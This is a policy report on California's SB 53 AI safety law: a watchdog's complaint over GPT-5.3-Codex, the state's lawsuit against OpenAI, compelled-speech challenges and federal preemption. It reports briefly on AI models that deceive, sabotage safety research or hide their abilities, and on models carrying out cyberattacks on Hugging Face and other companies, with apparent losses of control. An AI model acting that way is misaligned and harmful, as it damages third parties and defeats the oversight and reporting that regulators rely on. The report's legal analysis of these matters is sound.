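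### The first complaint under SB 53

On 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Within days the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, claimed that the release had violated the act. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the dispute.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that this rating required OpenAI to put in place the safeguards it had promised against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. It found no sign that OpenAI had done so before the release.

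OpenAI replied that the promise applied only to a model that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had shown no such autonomy in its tests, and that its internal safety advisers agreed. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", which it had tried to clarify in the safety report published with the model.

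The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't be sure the model lacked long-range autonomy, because OpenAI admits it has no definitive test for it and relies on substitutes. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had led the world on tests of completing tasks independently. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, didn't find the wording ambiguous at all.

OpenAI published its explanation when it released the model. If a company can wait until its promise becomes inconvenient to decide what it means, the promise constrains it little. But the state would have to prove a violation, and a judge might hesitate to fine a company for adopting one plausible reading of its own unclear sentence. An Illinois-style auditor could have asked OpenAI months earlier which reading it followed and put the answer on record.

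The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The Midas Project can't bring the case itself, because only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties under SB 53. As far as is publicly known, California has not fined anyone under the act.

Six months later, legislators still couldn't tell how the law was working. In August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, whose committee oversees the subject, found it "unclear" whether anyone was complying, so the public had little chance of finding out.

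### California's case against OpenAI

The Hugging Face breach led to several investigations. On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. Mission Local reports that members of Congress asked OpenAI for key records "to little avail". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened his own investigation and served a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). International Business Times UK dates the subpoena to October. Both dates could be right, since the complaint refers to more than one subpoena.

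In the complaint, Bonta accuses OpenAI of stonewalling and says it responded with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders about selected incidents. OpenAI denies being uncooperative. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company has engaged "constructively" with Bonta's office, published detailed technical and independent reports, and strengthened its safeguards.

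CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* reports that the lawsuit is the first any state has filed over the cyberattacks. When SB 53 passed, the law firm Jenner & Block predicted in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Bonta's office would take enforcement action on AI. The office has now done so, but this lawsuit does not seek to enforce SB 53.

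Bonta claims that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance. Both claims are made under much older laws, which the complaint's caption cites without citing SB 53. SB 53 could still be relevant, because a breach of almost any other statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which would violate SB 53 if those policies were part of its frontier AI framework.

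The older laws probably suit this case better. State officials had already decided that the breach fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, so a claim that OpenAI failed to report it would have been at a disadvantage from the start. A misleading statement can violate the Unfair Competition Law if it is likely to deceive the public, and that law has no good-faith exception like SB 53's. It also lets a judge order OpenAI to change its practices, whereas SB 53 provides only for fines.

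The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so 400 violations by one defendant would equal a single maximum fine under SB 53, which is $1 million. If the court counted 80 losses of control against both named OpenAI entities, the total would be only $400,000. But courts can count each misleading message as a separate violation. California won about $302 million from Johnson & Johnson this way in 2022, in a case over surgical mesh.

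The case could reveal more than the reporting laws have. OpenAI will have to answer the state's demands for evidence under a judge's supervision, and exhibits at a trial are usually public. But OpenAI can ask the judge to seal trade secrets, and a settlement could keep most of the evidence from becoming public. The court has not yet ruled on any of the allegations.

### Can the state make a company describe its risks?

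The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it, and companies have used it to challenge disclosure laws. Courts have long allowed the government to require sellers to state plain facts about their products. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court accepted such rules if the required information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the rule is reasonable and not too burdensome. Other compelled statements often face strict scrutiny, a test that few laws survive.

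The most relevant appeal is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), which the social media company X won. A California law required large platforms to report to the Attorney General whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation. California argued that the reports were factual accounts of existing policies. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that the requirement probably compelled companies to take positions on controversial subjects and would probably fail strict scrutiny. California agreed in a 2025 settlement not to enforce it.

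In a second case that year, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court objected to a law that made online businesses assess how their services might expose children to harmful content and submit those assessments confidentially to the Attorney General. A state therefore can't avoid a compelled-speech challenge just by making reports confidential instead of public.

A developer could argue that SB 53 has the same defect. The act makes large developers explain how they think about the likelihood that an AI model will cause a catastrophe, which is disputed. California could reply that the act concerns physical danger from a company's own product, not the company's opinion of other people's speech. Some disclosures, such as a model's release date or whether an outsider tested it, are plainly factual.

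California's reply seems stronger for the basic items in the transparency report than for the framework. Requiring more specific facts, such as which tests a company ran and the scores, would make the law safer still and the reports more useful.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has brought a test of these arguments against AB 2013, California's separate law on training data. It sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. According to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that its datasets are valuable because they aren't public. xAI also claims that the law compels speech, as PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets* explains.

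The state argues that AB 2013 requires only a high-level summary of the data, and that buyers can use it to compare products. In March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal declined to block the law while the case continued. He wasn't persuaded that xAI had identified trade secrets the law would force it to reveal, or that the law required it to give its opinions. The ruling was preliminary, and a later one could differ.

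A win for xAI on trade secrets might not do much damage to SB 53, because the law lets developers redact them. A win on compelled speech would be more serious. Simpson notes in *xAI v. Bonta* that xAI also sued over Colorado's AI law in April 2026, on constitutional grounds.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress could end the state duties without a court ruling. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws. The Senate removed it in July by a vote of 99 to 1. Supporters tried again that autumn with a provision in the annual defense bill, and 36 attorneys general wrote to oppose it, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*. Congress passed the defense bill without the provision.

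On 11 December 2025, while the defense bill was still before the Senate, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs Congress, a court, or an agency with the legal authority to override it.

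Supporters of a single federal rule argue that AI models are used across state lines and that fifty different laws would be expensive to follow. Some of them want strong regulation. Ro Khanna, a California congressman who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that "the better way to regulate it is at the federal level" and has called for a federal AI safety institute.

The attorneys general agree that Congress should act but want to keep their own powers in the meantime. Bonta's office says AI changes too quickly for states to give up their ability to respond. The complaint about fifty different laws is weaker for reporting than for other AI rules, because California, New York and Illinois require the same eleven items in a transparency report. It is stronger for incident reports, where a company must track different deadlines and agencies.

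As of mid-November 2026, Congress had passed no law that overrides SB 53. CNA reports that some members have proposed requiring developers of the most powerful models to undergo independent security audits. The major AI companies have signed an agreement with the White House to develop AI responsibly, but NPR notes that the agreement isn't binding.

How much state law survives would depend on the wording of any federal law. Congress could replace the state reporting duties with a stricter national one, or cancel them and require nothing in their place. It might also leave general consumer-protection and nuisance laws alone, so California could still pursue its suit against OpenAI even if it lost SB 53.
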